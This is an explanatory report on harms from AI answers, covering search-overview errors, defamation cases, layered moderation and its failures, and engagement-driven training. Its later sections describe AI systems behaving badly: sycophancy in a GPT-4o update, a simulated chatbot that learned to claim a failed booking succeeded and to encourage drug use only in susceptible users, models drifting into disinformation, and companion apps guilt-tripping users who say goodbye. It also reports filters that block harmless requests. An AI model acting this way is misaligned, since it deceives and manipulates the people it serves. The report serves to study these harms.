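### An answer above the links

People who open ChatGPT have chosen to consult an AI system, but Google puts its AI overview above the ordinary results for people who only meant to search. Xu and colleagues suspect that many of them do not realise a machine wrote it. Google says that more than two billion people see these overviews. Among the trending searches in the audit, overviews appeared for 65% of those worded as questions but less than 10% of the rest. People who know little about a subject are probably more likely to type a full question, so the people least able to spot an error may see the most overviews.

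The placement also changes who seems to be making the claim. Ordinary results show bad medical advice under the name of a forum or an unfamiliar blog, beside pages that may contradict it, while an overview presents the same advice as a plain statement at the top of Google's page. Toniolo (2026), in *Affidarsi ai risultati dell'IA per le ricerche su Google*, argues that overviews have lent legitimacy to conspiracy theories that fact-checkers refuted long ago.

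Fewer people open a source when a results page includes an AI summary. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to those with a summary.

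People do check some answers. In a 2025 survey by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, a third of those who had seen AI answers in search said they always or often clicked through to the sources, and a slightly larger group said they sometimes did. Judging by Pew's figures, people probably overestimate how often they do this. However, clicks are an imperfect measure of care, because nobody needs to verify the running time of a film, and someone worried about a medicine may phone a pharmacist instead. The figures also don't show whether people check the answers that are wrong, since a false answer gives them no particular reason to be suspicious.

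### Injuries to people who believe an answer

In 2025, doctors in Seattle described in a medical journal the case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT, then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online. After three months he came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromide poisoning, which was common a century ago and is now rare, and spent three weeks in hospital.

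The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an old version what could replace chloride, it mentioned bromide and noted that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning. The answer he received may have been correct for another purpose, such as cleaning. If so, the harm came from a true statement that did not fit the question he had in mind, and a fact-checker who saw only the answer would have found no error.

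Search summaries have also produced dangerous advice. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that a Google AI Overview contained advice for people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists recommend the opposite, because patients who lose too much weight may become too weak for treatment. The newspaper did not identify a patient who had followed the advice. Google disputed some of the newspaper's criticisms but removed overviews for certain searches about liver tests.

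Average results are fairly good despite these cases. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, health had the best record of any subject, with 95% of claims supported, which may reflect stricter rules at Google. But the sample contained only 74 health overviews, and a wrong opening time lowers the support rate as much as a wrong dose does. Nobody has a reliable count of the people injured by false medical answers, and most of them would have no reason to tell a doctor where the advice came from.

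People may also fail to benefit from a model that can answer correctly. In an Oxford experiment with 1,298 British adults, language models working alone identified a relevant condition in 95% of medical scenarios. People using the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than a group who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Some participants left out important symptoms, and others received several suggestions but did not pick the right one. The models tested are now old, but a more knowledgeable model could still miss a symptom that its user forgot to mention.

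### People whom an answer falsely describes

A false answer about a person can harm them even if they never use the system. In December 2025, a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after a Google summary wrongly described him as a sex offender. The summary had apparently confused him with another man of the same surname. The organisers apologised when they learned of the error, but he had already lost the booking. He learned of the false summary only because they told him why they had cancelled. Other people may lose a job or a tenant in the same way and never learn the reason.

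The obvious legal remedy is a defamation claim. In most American cases, this requires a false statement of fact, communication to someone else, some degree of fault and, often, proof of damage. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, brought the first defamation case against OpenAI to reach a judgment. In May 2023, Fred Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that had nothing to do with Walters. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group.

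Riehl doubted the accusation, established within about an hour and a half that it was false, and never published it. In May 2025, the court ruled for OpenAI. It held that a reader in Riehl's position, who had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors, would not have taken the output as fact. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had suffered no damage. Because the ruling depended heavily on Riehl's caution, it gives less guidance on cases in which a reader believes the output and acts on it.

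Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that AI Overviews falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company and linked to pages that did not support the claim. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result, and it is seeking at least $110 million. If it can prove these allegations, it will be able to show that readers were deceived and put a dollar figure on its loss, which Walters could not do. It still has to show that Google was at fault, which is difficult when no employee wrote or saw the statement. Lawyers may instead argue about what Google did after it learned of the error.

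In a third American case, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck says Google's AI systems falsely accused him of crimes including sexual assault. Google responded that he had not identified anyone who was misled. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the court refused to dismiss his suit. The decision allows the case to continue but does not establish that Google defamed him. Starbuck had earlier settled a similar claim against Meta, which took him on as an adviser on political bias in AI.

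In June 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for AI Overviews that had falsely linked two local publishers to scams (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Forrester writes that two German courts now treat such answers as the platform's own speech. Under this reasoning, Google can't defend itself by saying that it merely points to what other people have published. The reasoning fits the facts well when no cited page contains the accusation. However, it may not stand, because MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is contesting the Munich decision.

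Liability could also make the answers less useful. In *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, Manic (2026) predicts that cautious systems will stop naming businesses they cannot clearly identify. That would protect a company like Wolf River from a false accusation, but a small firm with a common name might no longer appear in the answers.

OpenAI has already used a crude version of this remedy. In 2023, ChatGPT falsely said that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had exposed a bribery scandal, had been convicted in it. Hood threatened to sue. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its reply whenever it was about to write his name. The filter blocked the false story, but it also blocked any true answer about him or anyone else named Brian Hood.

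## How moderation of generated content fails

The block on Brian Hood's name is a small example of moderation, which is a service's use of rules, filters and human review to prevent, limit or remove harmful material. Most large chatbot companies use several safeguards in sequence, hoping that a later one will catch what an earlier one misses.

### The layers in order

Suppose a 13-year-old girl asks a chatbot for a diet to lose ten kilos in a month. A company with a full set of safeguards has seven chances to deal with the request.

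| Layer | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Written policy | The company's rules forbid dangerous diet advice, especially to children |
| Training | The model has learned to decline and to suggest talking to a doctor or parent |
| Operating instructions | Text at the start of the context tells the model that this user is under 18 |
| Check on the request | A classifier flags a possible eating disorder |
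| Check on the output | If the model writes a starvation diet anyway, another classifier blocks it |
| Account review | Software or staff notice that she has asked similar questions for weeks |
| Escalation to people | The company alerts a parent |

If the model and the output classifier each fail one time in ten, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail one time in a hundred. In practice the failures are often related, because an unusual request can cause both to fail.

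OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes ChatGPT's last layers of moderation. Automated systems scan conversations using classifiers, blocklists, hash matching and reasoning models. Trained reviewers then read flagged conversations in context and decide whether to dismiss the flag, ban the user or investigate further. Banned users can appeal. The company may notify a parent whose account is linked to that of a teenager in acute distress, and it tells the police when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible risk" to other people. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), however, it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

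### What the tools tell their users

Most companies explain much less. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed published policies, collected in late 2024, for 14 American tools that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. The lists of forbidden content were long but scattered over many pages. All 14 sets of policies banned attempts to get around the restrictions, and 12 made users responsible for the output.

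The policies were vaguer about enforcement. Seven mentioned automated filters and five mentioned human review. Six explained how to report a breach of copyright, but only five explained how to report harmful output in general. Five described a way to appeal, usually against an account suspension rather than a blocked request. DreamStudio, an image generator, advised users unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt. Companies may do more than their policies mention.

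The researchers also read 130 Reddit threads, with 3,839 comments, about creative work on six of the tools. Users described filters that blocked requests for pornography, scams and hate speech, and some welcomed the filters. Users also made many complaints about the tools refusing harmless requests. Like other complaints on Reddit, the threads show what kinds of problems occur but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

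### Rules that permit the harm

In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set the rules for the company's chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), a reprint of the story, the rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. They also allowed chatbots to give false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, as Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* reports, and removed the passages on romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them.

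A better classifier would not have prevented this. If the rules allow a flirtatious reply to a child, the people who label training examples will mark it as acceptable, and a classifier that lets it through is working as intended. The company's error rates won't reveal the problem either, because they measure errors against those same rules. The document does not show how often Meta's chatbots wrote such replies.

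Evelyn Douek, a Stanford scholar of online speech regulation, was puzzled that Meta would let its chatbots produce some of this material. In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), she distinguishes between a platform letting a user post something troubling and the platform producing it itself. A platform might tolerate a user's racist argument because it values the user's freedom to speak, but that reason is much weaker when the company's own software writes the argument.

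Rules can also conflict. The *First Amended Complaint* in *Raine*, the lawsuit over the suicide of a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, alleges that OpenAI's rules required its GPT-4o model to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant. If so, the model was not supposed to ask about a user's purpose even though the right answer often depended on it.

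### Harm that the checks miss

Classifiers learn from labelled examples and do worst on material that differs from those examples. Developers have far more examples in English than in languages such as Yoruba, and safeguards tend to be weaker in less common languages. A classifier that checks one message at a time can also miss harm that builds up in small steps, as in many of the abusive requests to Grok for edited photographs.

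Safeguards are particularly weak in long conversations. On the day Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, it said, a chatbot might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. The complaint cites OpenAI tests in which GPT-4o correctly handled requests for self-harm instructions 100% of the time when each test was a single prompt, but 73.5% of the time when the tests were conversations with several turns. The second set of tests may have been harder in other ways too, so length may not explain the whole difference.

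One likely cause is that the conversation crowds out everything else in the context. Instructions of 2,000 tokens make up half of a 4,000-token context but only 2% of a 100,000-token one. Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened, simply because they contain more replies:

chance of at least one bad reply = 1 − (share of replies that are safe)^(number of replies)

If 99% of replies to a distressed user are safe and failures are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is about 10% over ten replies and 87% over two hundred.

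OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) has since reported progress with "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that are kept for a limited time so that ChatGPT can connect a new request with something the user wrote in another chat. In the company's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes, which could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious with a user.

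### Warnings that lead nowhere

According to the *Raine* complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, when he died. The complaint says that the systems never stopped a conversation and that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). A photograph he sent on his last day should have been alarming, but it scored 0% for self-harm risk.

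These are the plaintiffs' figures, and no court has tested them. They are compatible with OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT directed the 16-year-old to help more than 100 times, because a referral inside the chat does not bring in another person. The human review that OpenAI described in August 2025 was for users who planned to harm others. A single message with a score of 50% is weak evidence of danger, but twenty flagged messages a week from the same teenager are much stronger evidence, which a system can detect only if it combines flags across messages. Cutting him off might have made things worse, so involving someone who could check on him would probably have been more useful.

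In another case, OpenAI's staff did see the warning. In June 2025, the company's systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, over messages about violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to act, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible or imminent plan" for serious physical harm. Van Rootselaar opened a second account. On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that OpenAI found the second account only after the police had named her.

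OpenAI later said it would refer the first account to the police if it discovered the account today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. Its referral criteria can now cover users who never mention a target, a method or a time. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised to the town in April. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026). The province has since sued, alleging that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

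The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California ordered the release of most of the chat logs on 8 December, over OpenAI's objections. The logs may help show how much danger was visible in June 2025 and whether earlier layers failed. The magazine Mother Jones, relying on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made and later advised her on improving it.

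### Blocking fiction, art and requests for help

The Reddit users in the study by Gao and colleagues mostly complained that filters blocked harmless requests. ChatGPT's image generator blocked one user's request for a "headshot", a common word for a portrait, apparently because the filter treated the word as a reference to shooting. Others found that requests for ordinary pictures of children set off filters meant to catch child abuse. Microsoft's image generator blocked a request for a picture of Batman marrying Catwoman but allowed one of two other comic-book heroes, Nightwing and Starfire, getting married.

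Users of all six tools wrote that the filters did not account for the purpose of their work. Horror and fantasy writers ran into rules against violence, and romance writers into rules against sexual content. One user noted that a story set in medieval times will probably contain fighting. OpenAI agrees that purpose matters. *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* states that ChatGPT should not give instructions for suicide by default but should help an adult write a story in which a character dies by suicide. The model has to judge from the text alone whether the user is a novelist, and a mistake either way can cause harm. A filter that blocked every mention of self-harm would also block a father asking how to talk to his daughter about it.

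Refusals often came without a useful explanation. When a user asked ChatGPT why it had withheld one of four pencil sketches of foxes, it replied that it did not know. In other cases it gave reasons that users thought were made up. They may well have been right, because the filter can be separate software that the model has no information about. One person waited five months to recover a banned account. Another received so many warnings for harmless prompts that they stopped trying new ideas and eventually stopped using the tool. A company that counts only blocked requests will miss the requests that users have become afraid to make.

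### Complaints from people who never used the tool

Many reporting features are built into the product, such as a thumbs-down button beneath an answer. A person described in the answer may not have an account and may never see it. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned of Google's false summary about him only from the organisers who had cancelled his concert. Gao and colleagues counted the tools that explain how users can report bad output, but did not test whether a non-user could complain and get a result.

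Some companies accept privacy requests from anyone, but a request may achieve little. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and could block it only by blocking everything else about him. OpenAI has no stored post to correct or delete, as a forum moderator would.

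A complaints system that works for people who don't use the service would have to accept reports without an account or a link, since a private reply has no public web address. These people may have only a screenshot or a friend's description. Staff would then have to check whether the AI system still produces the material, which may depend on context they cannot see.

### Why most alarms are false

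False alarms complicate OpenAI's estimates of distressed users, and they matter even more when a service has to act on each flag. Suppose a service checks one million conversations, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
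| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier is right about 99% of all conversations, but under 9% of its flags are right:

950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%

Catching every harmful conversation would raise the share of flagged conversations that are actually harmful to only 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. A company can reduce false alarms by flagging only conversations with higher scores, but it will then miss more of the harmful ones. OpenAI faced this choice in 2025, when it said that harmful content usually got through because a classifier had underestimated its severity. Lowering the threshold for flagging would catch some of those cases but also flag more innocent people.

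### Reviewers, privacy and the police

If a reviewer spends five minutes on each of the 10,940 flagged conversations, the work takes about 912 hours, or 114 eight-hour days. A service with 100 million conversations a day would need more than 11,000 reviewers. They would spend most of their time reading harmless private conversations, including some of the most personal ones, because those resemble a crisis. OpenAI says it limits reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality, but a user who has described a violent dream may still object to a stranger reading it.

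A second check makes flags much more reliable. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it will confirm about 903 harmful conversations and only 100 harmless ones, so 90% of the remaining flags will be right. But the number of missed harmful conversations will roughly double, from 50 to about 98. Real checks do less well because both may wrongly flag the same convincing horror story.

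Planned violence is much rarer than harmful conversations in general. If 1 conversation in 100,000 involved a real plan, the first classifier would flag nine or ten real plans among about 10,000 false alarms. Nobody could sensibly send the police to every flagged user. A visit from armed officers can be dangerous for a person in crisis, and people who fear one may stop confiding in anyone, including chatbots.

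This arithmetic is a weaker defence of OpenAI's decision about Van Rootselaar. Reviewers had already read her messages, judged them serious enough for a ban and argued about calling the police. The share of real threats among such accounts is presumably far higher than among the 10,000 raw flags, though it could still be small. Anyone setting a threshold for referral, such as the national one that Eby has called for, would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI banned and how many of their owners never hurt anyone, and lawsuits about one attacker are unlikely to supply those numbers.

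How much evidence a service needs should depend on what it will do with a flag. Showing a crisis line to ten people who don't need it does little harm, so weak evidence is enough. Alerting a parent is more serious, particularly if a teenager is afraid of that parent. Calling the police requires the strongest evidence. OpenAI said in April 2026 that it would soon let adults name a trusted contact whom it could notify, an option between showing a hotline number and calling the police.

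### Guessing who is a child

Many of the strongest protections apply only to children, so the service has to work out which users are children. In January 2026, OpenAI began using a model to estimate whether each ChatGPT user is under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the age of the account, the times of day when the person is active, how they use the service and the age they gave. An adult mistaken for a child can restore full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since August, anyone who says they are 13 to 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, is automatically placed in a separate version. The chatbot in that version should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

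OpenAI's announcement gave no error rate. In March 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the age-detection system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million under-18s who use ChatGPT each week. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version, some of whom thought that proving their age invaded their privacy.

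Children are common among ChatGPT's users, so false alarms are less of a problem in detecting them than in detecting planned violence. If the system mistook 5% of 700 million adults for children (both figures are assumptions), the teen version would hold 88 million children and 35 million adults, so about 72% of its users would belong there. The system would still misclassify 47 million people, counting those adults and the 12 million children it mistook for adults.

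A test by Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, suggests that ChatGPT's age prediction system can be slow to recognise a child. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes about 1,000 prompts that testers sent over a week from accounts registered to adults. The testers wrote about starting puberty and middle-school homework, and later said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT mentioned that age in a reply, but the accounts stayed in the adult version. A week may be too short for a system that relies on patterns of use, and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that predictions can change over time. However, a user's repeated statements that she is 13 are good reason to doubt that she is an adult, and OpenAI had said that it would choose the safer version when unsure.

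The same team tested accounts registered to teenagers before and after the August launch, using many of the same prompts. The new version refused sexual role-play and more often encouraged users to talk to a trusted adult. But when clinicians thought a prompt called for a crisis resource, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. No parent received an alert from a new account, even after a tester had discussed self-harm or an eating disorder for an hour. Parents received four alerts from accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations.

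OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, which may explain some of these failures, but Fowler writes that others occurred well after those first hours. Common Sense Media is not neutral, since it wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until its protections work, but its criticism is also based on a before-and-after comparison.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate published another test in December 2026. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that harmful responses to teen accounts rose to 82% after the researchers disguised risky requests. That figure reflects deliberate evasion, so the rate would be lower for a teenager who asks plainly. One account, registered to a 13-year-old, received a zero-calorie meal plan. The researchers also found that parental alerts varied across the four countries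 tested.

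## What happens when a service rewards engagement

Moderation catches only what a company has decided to forbid. A reply that flatters a user or keeps her talking for ten more minutes usually breaks no rule, and the company may even reward such replies.

Engagement is how much people use a service, measured by things such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits. Companies can reward engagement in training by giving higher scores to replies that keep people talking. When they test two versions of a chatbot on different groups of users, they can keep the version that people use more. They can also add interface features that bring people back, such as notifications. A company that leaves engagement out of training can still end up with a chatbot that pushes users to keep talking if it tests ten versions and keeps the one with the most return visits.

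### How a worse reply can win

Suppose a chatbot has two possible replies to the question about wine and sleeping tablets. Reply A is a plain no, with a one-sentence reason. Reply B is vaguer and ends by asking how the user has been sleeping. On a scale from 0 to 1, A scores 0.8 for usefulness and B scores 0.6. The chance that the user writes back is 0.3 after A and 0.7 after B. The company trains the model with this reward:

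reward = usefulness + λ × chance of prolonging the chat

The weight, λ, sets how much a longer chat counts.

| λ | Reward for A | Reward for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.78 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Tie |
| 0.75 | 1.03 | 1.13 | B |

B scores higher once λ exceeds 0.5, even though nobody asked for a worse answer. An engineer might have set λ at 0.6 only to help choose between replies that were about equally useful.

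The effect on conversation length is larger than it looks. If the chance of continuing stays the same after every reply, then:

average number of replies = 1 / (1 − chance of continuing)

Replies like A give an average of 1.4 per conversation, compared with 3.3 for replies like B. A manager who looked only at conversation length would think the new version was a great success.

### An early test on real users

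*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes live tests that Chai, an app on which people talk to chatbot characters, ran on groups of about 10,000 new users. The chatbot ran on GPT-J, a small model that is now long out of date. Chai had already trained it further on novels and other literature, and found that this made its replies more captivating. The chatbot itself stayed the same during the tests. It wrote four possible replies to each message, and a second model picked the one with the highest score.

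The company trained that scoring model on records of past conversations instead of paying people to rate replies. One version favoured replies after which users had kept talking. A second favoured replies that users had not asked the app to replace, and a third combined the two. The table compares each version over 30 days with the same chatbot without a scoring model.

| What the scoring model favoured | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
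|---|---|---|
| Replies that keep the chat going | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Replies users do not ask to replace | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users had still been active on day 30 without the scoring model, the best version would have raised that to about 13%.

The version that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back, so conversation length and return visits measure different things. Chai did not test whether users were better or worse off. Its researchers treated engagement as a social chatbot's main goal and assumed that people who kept talking were enjoying themselves.

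### Why chatbots flatter

Ratings can reward flattery even when a company does not measure engagement. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which of two answers people would prefer. A model trained on such preferences will learn to agree. Some of this tendency may already be present after the first stage of training, which uses ordinary text, and researchers have not settled how much each stage contributes.

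A model trained on users' ratings can also learn to flatter different people in different ways, because each user's context is full of clues about that user. When a paid rater judges an answer, the context usually contains nothing about the rater, so training can favour only what pleases raters in general.

The best-documented case in a real product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

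OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seemed useful because a thumbs-down often identifies a bad answer. But OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Stored memory also worsened sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so in general.

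The company had a chance to stop the update before launch, when some expert testers reported that it "felt" slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, however, and it released the update because automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. That November, The New York Times reported, citing employees, that people given the new version had also been more likely to return each day.

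OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also committed to blocking launches over problems such as sycophancy, even when user tests look good. Both documents are OpenAI's early explanations of its own mistake. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

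Many users liked GPT-4o's warmth even after the rollback. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 that August, so many people complained that the company soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. A company that makes its chatbot less flattering may therefore lose customers to a competitor that does not.

### Training a model on its most susceptible users

A model that flatters everyone is fairly easy to notice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether training on users' ratings could produce a model that behaves badly with only a few people. In the simulation, a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote replies, and other language models played the users and rated the replies. Training then made highly rated replies more likely, and the process repeated.

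In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The simulated users gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted this, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described temptations such as drug use or theft. When only 2% of them gave high ratings for encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave sensible advice to nearly everyone else.

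The arithmetic explains why such a small group can matter:

average rating = 0.98 × rating from most users + 0.02 × rating from susceptible users

Encouraging everyone to take drugs would lower the first part of the sum, but encouraging only the susceptible users raises the second part without changing the first. Training therefore reinforces this targeting whenever the context contains enough clues to tell the groups apart. In the main experiment, the susceptible users' descriptions implied that they were gullible, but the result did not depend on that clue. An inspector who read 100 random conversations would find about two bad ones.

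Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot went from lying about the booking to a subtler fault, trying to talk users out of travelling. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change in models that had learned to do harm.

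The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would give a thumbs-up to dangerous advice. They acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. But some people reward bad advice, and the simulation gives companies a good reason to check separately how a model treats unusual users, instead of relying on an average.

### Competing for an audience

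Competition could have a similar effect on what models write for others. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between pairs of messages. Training then made the models more likely to write the kind of message the audience chose. This study was also a simulation, apart from one check with human readers.

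After training, false or harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models were told to be truthful. For example, one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material.

The most quoted result, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, comes from one model, Qwen. Its share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% as its posts became more popular with the simulated audience. Posts from the other model, Llama, also became more popular, but the share with disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. The abstract's election figures also need care, because the 4.9-point gain in votes comes from Llama and the 22.3% rise in disinformation comes from Qwen.

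Human readers preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. El and Zou did not test whether people also preferred the political statements or the posts. Their results suggest that competing for an audience can make a model less truthful, but not always, since Llama's false posts decreased.

### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

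People often say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a friend. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that between 11% and 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records included a goodbye. An app can detect that message and try to keep the user there longer.

The researchers tested how six apps reply when a user says goodbye, collecting 200 replies from each. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for instance, it made the user feel guilty, ignored the goodbye or hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, averaging 37.4% across these five. Flourish, a wellbeing app, gave no manipulative replies.

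The audit used real apps but simulated the user, with GPT-4o writing four messages to each chatbot before the goodbye, so the abstract's phrase "real farewells" is misleading. The audit also does not show whether anyone designed these replies to keep people talking. A model trained on romantic fiction could produce clingy replies without the company intending it, although the company could still test for such replies and remove them.

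To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues paid 1,161 American adults to talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The neutral reply was slightly different in this experiment.

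| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 43 |
| A role-played grab of the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 1.46 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 48 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 0.93 | 70 |

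People stayed for an average of 98 seconds after the hint, compared with 16 after a neutral farewell. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain the extra use. In a sample of people who answered a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving and 43% replied politely, as if it would be rude to leave without answering.

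The delays were short, and the researchers did not follow participants long enough to learn whether the tactics caused dependence. But the table suggests that a company that monitored only usage and cancellations would see no reason to remove the hint from its product, because the hint prolonged the chat most without making people want to leave the app.

### Design choices around the conversation

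Designers can encourage use without changing the model. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) reviews 27 articles on harmful designs in AI products. It judges a design by its effects, whatever its makers intended, which is sensible because outsiders rarely know what they intended.

One study in the review describes phone notifications from social chatbots as a form of nagging that forces people into social situations. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Meta was training chatbots to message users first. A chatbot could do this only within 14 days of a conversation the user had started, and only if the user had sent at least five messages. It would stop if the user ignored the first follow-up. These limits would prevent the worst nagging, but an unprompted message from a character that someone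 confides in is harder to ignore than an advert, and it can arrive when that person has decided to take a break.

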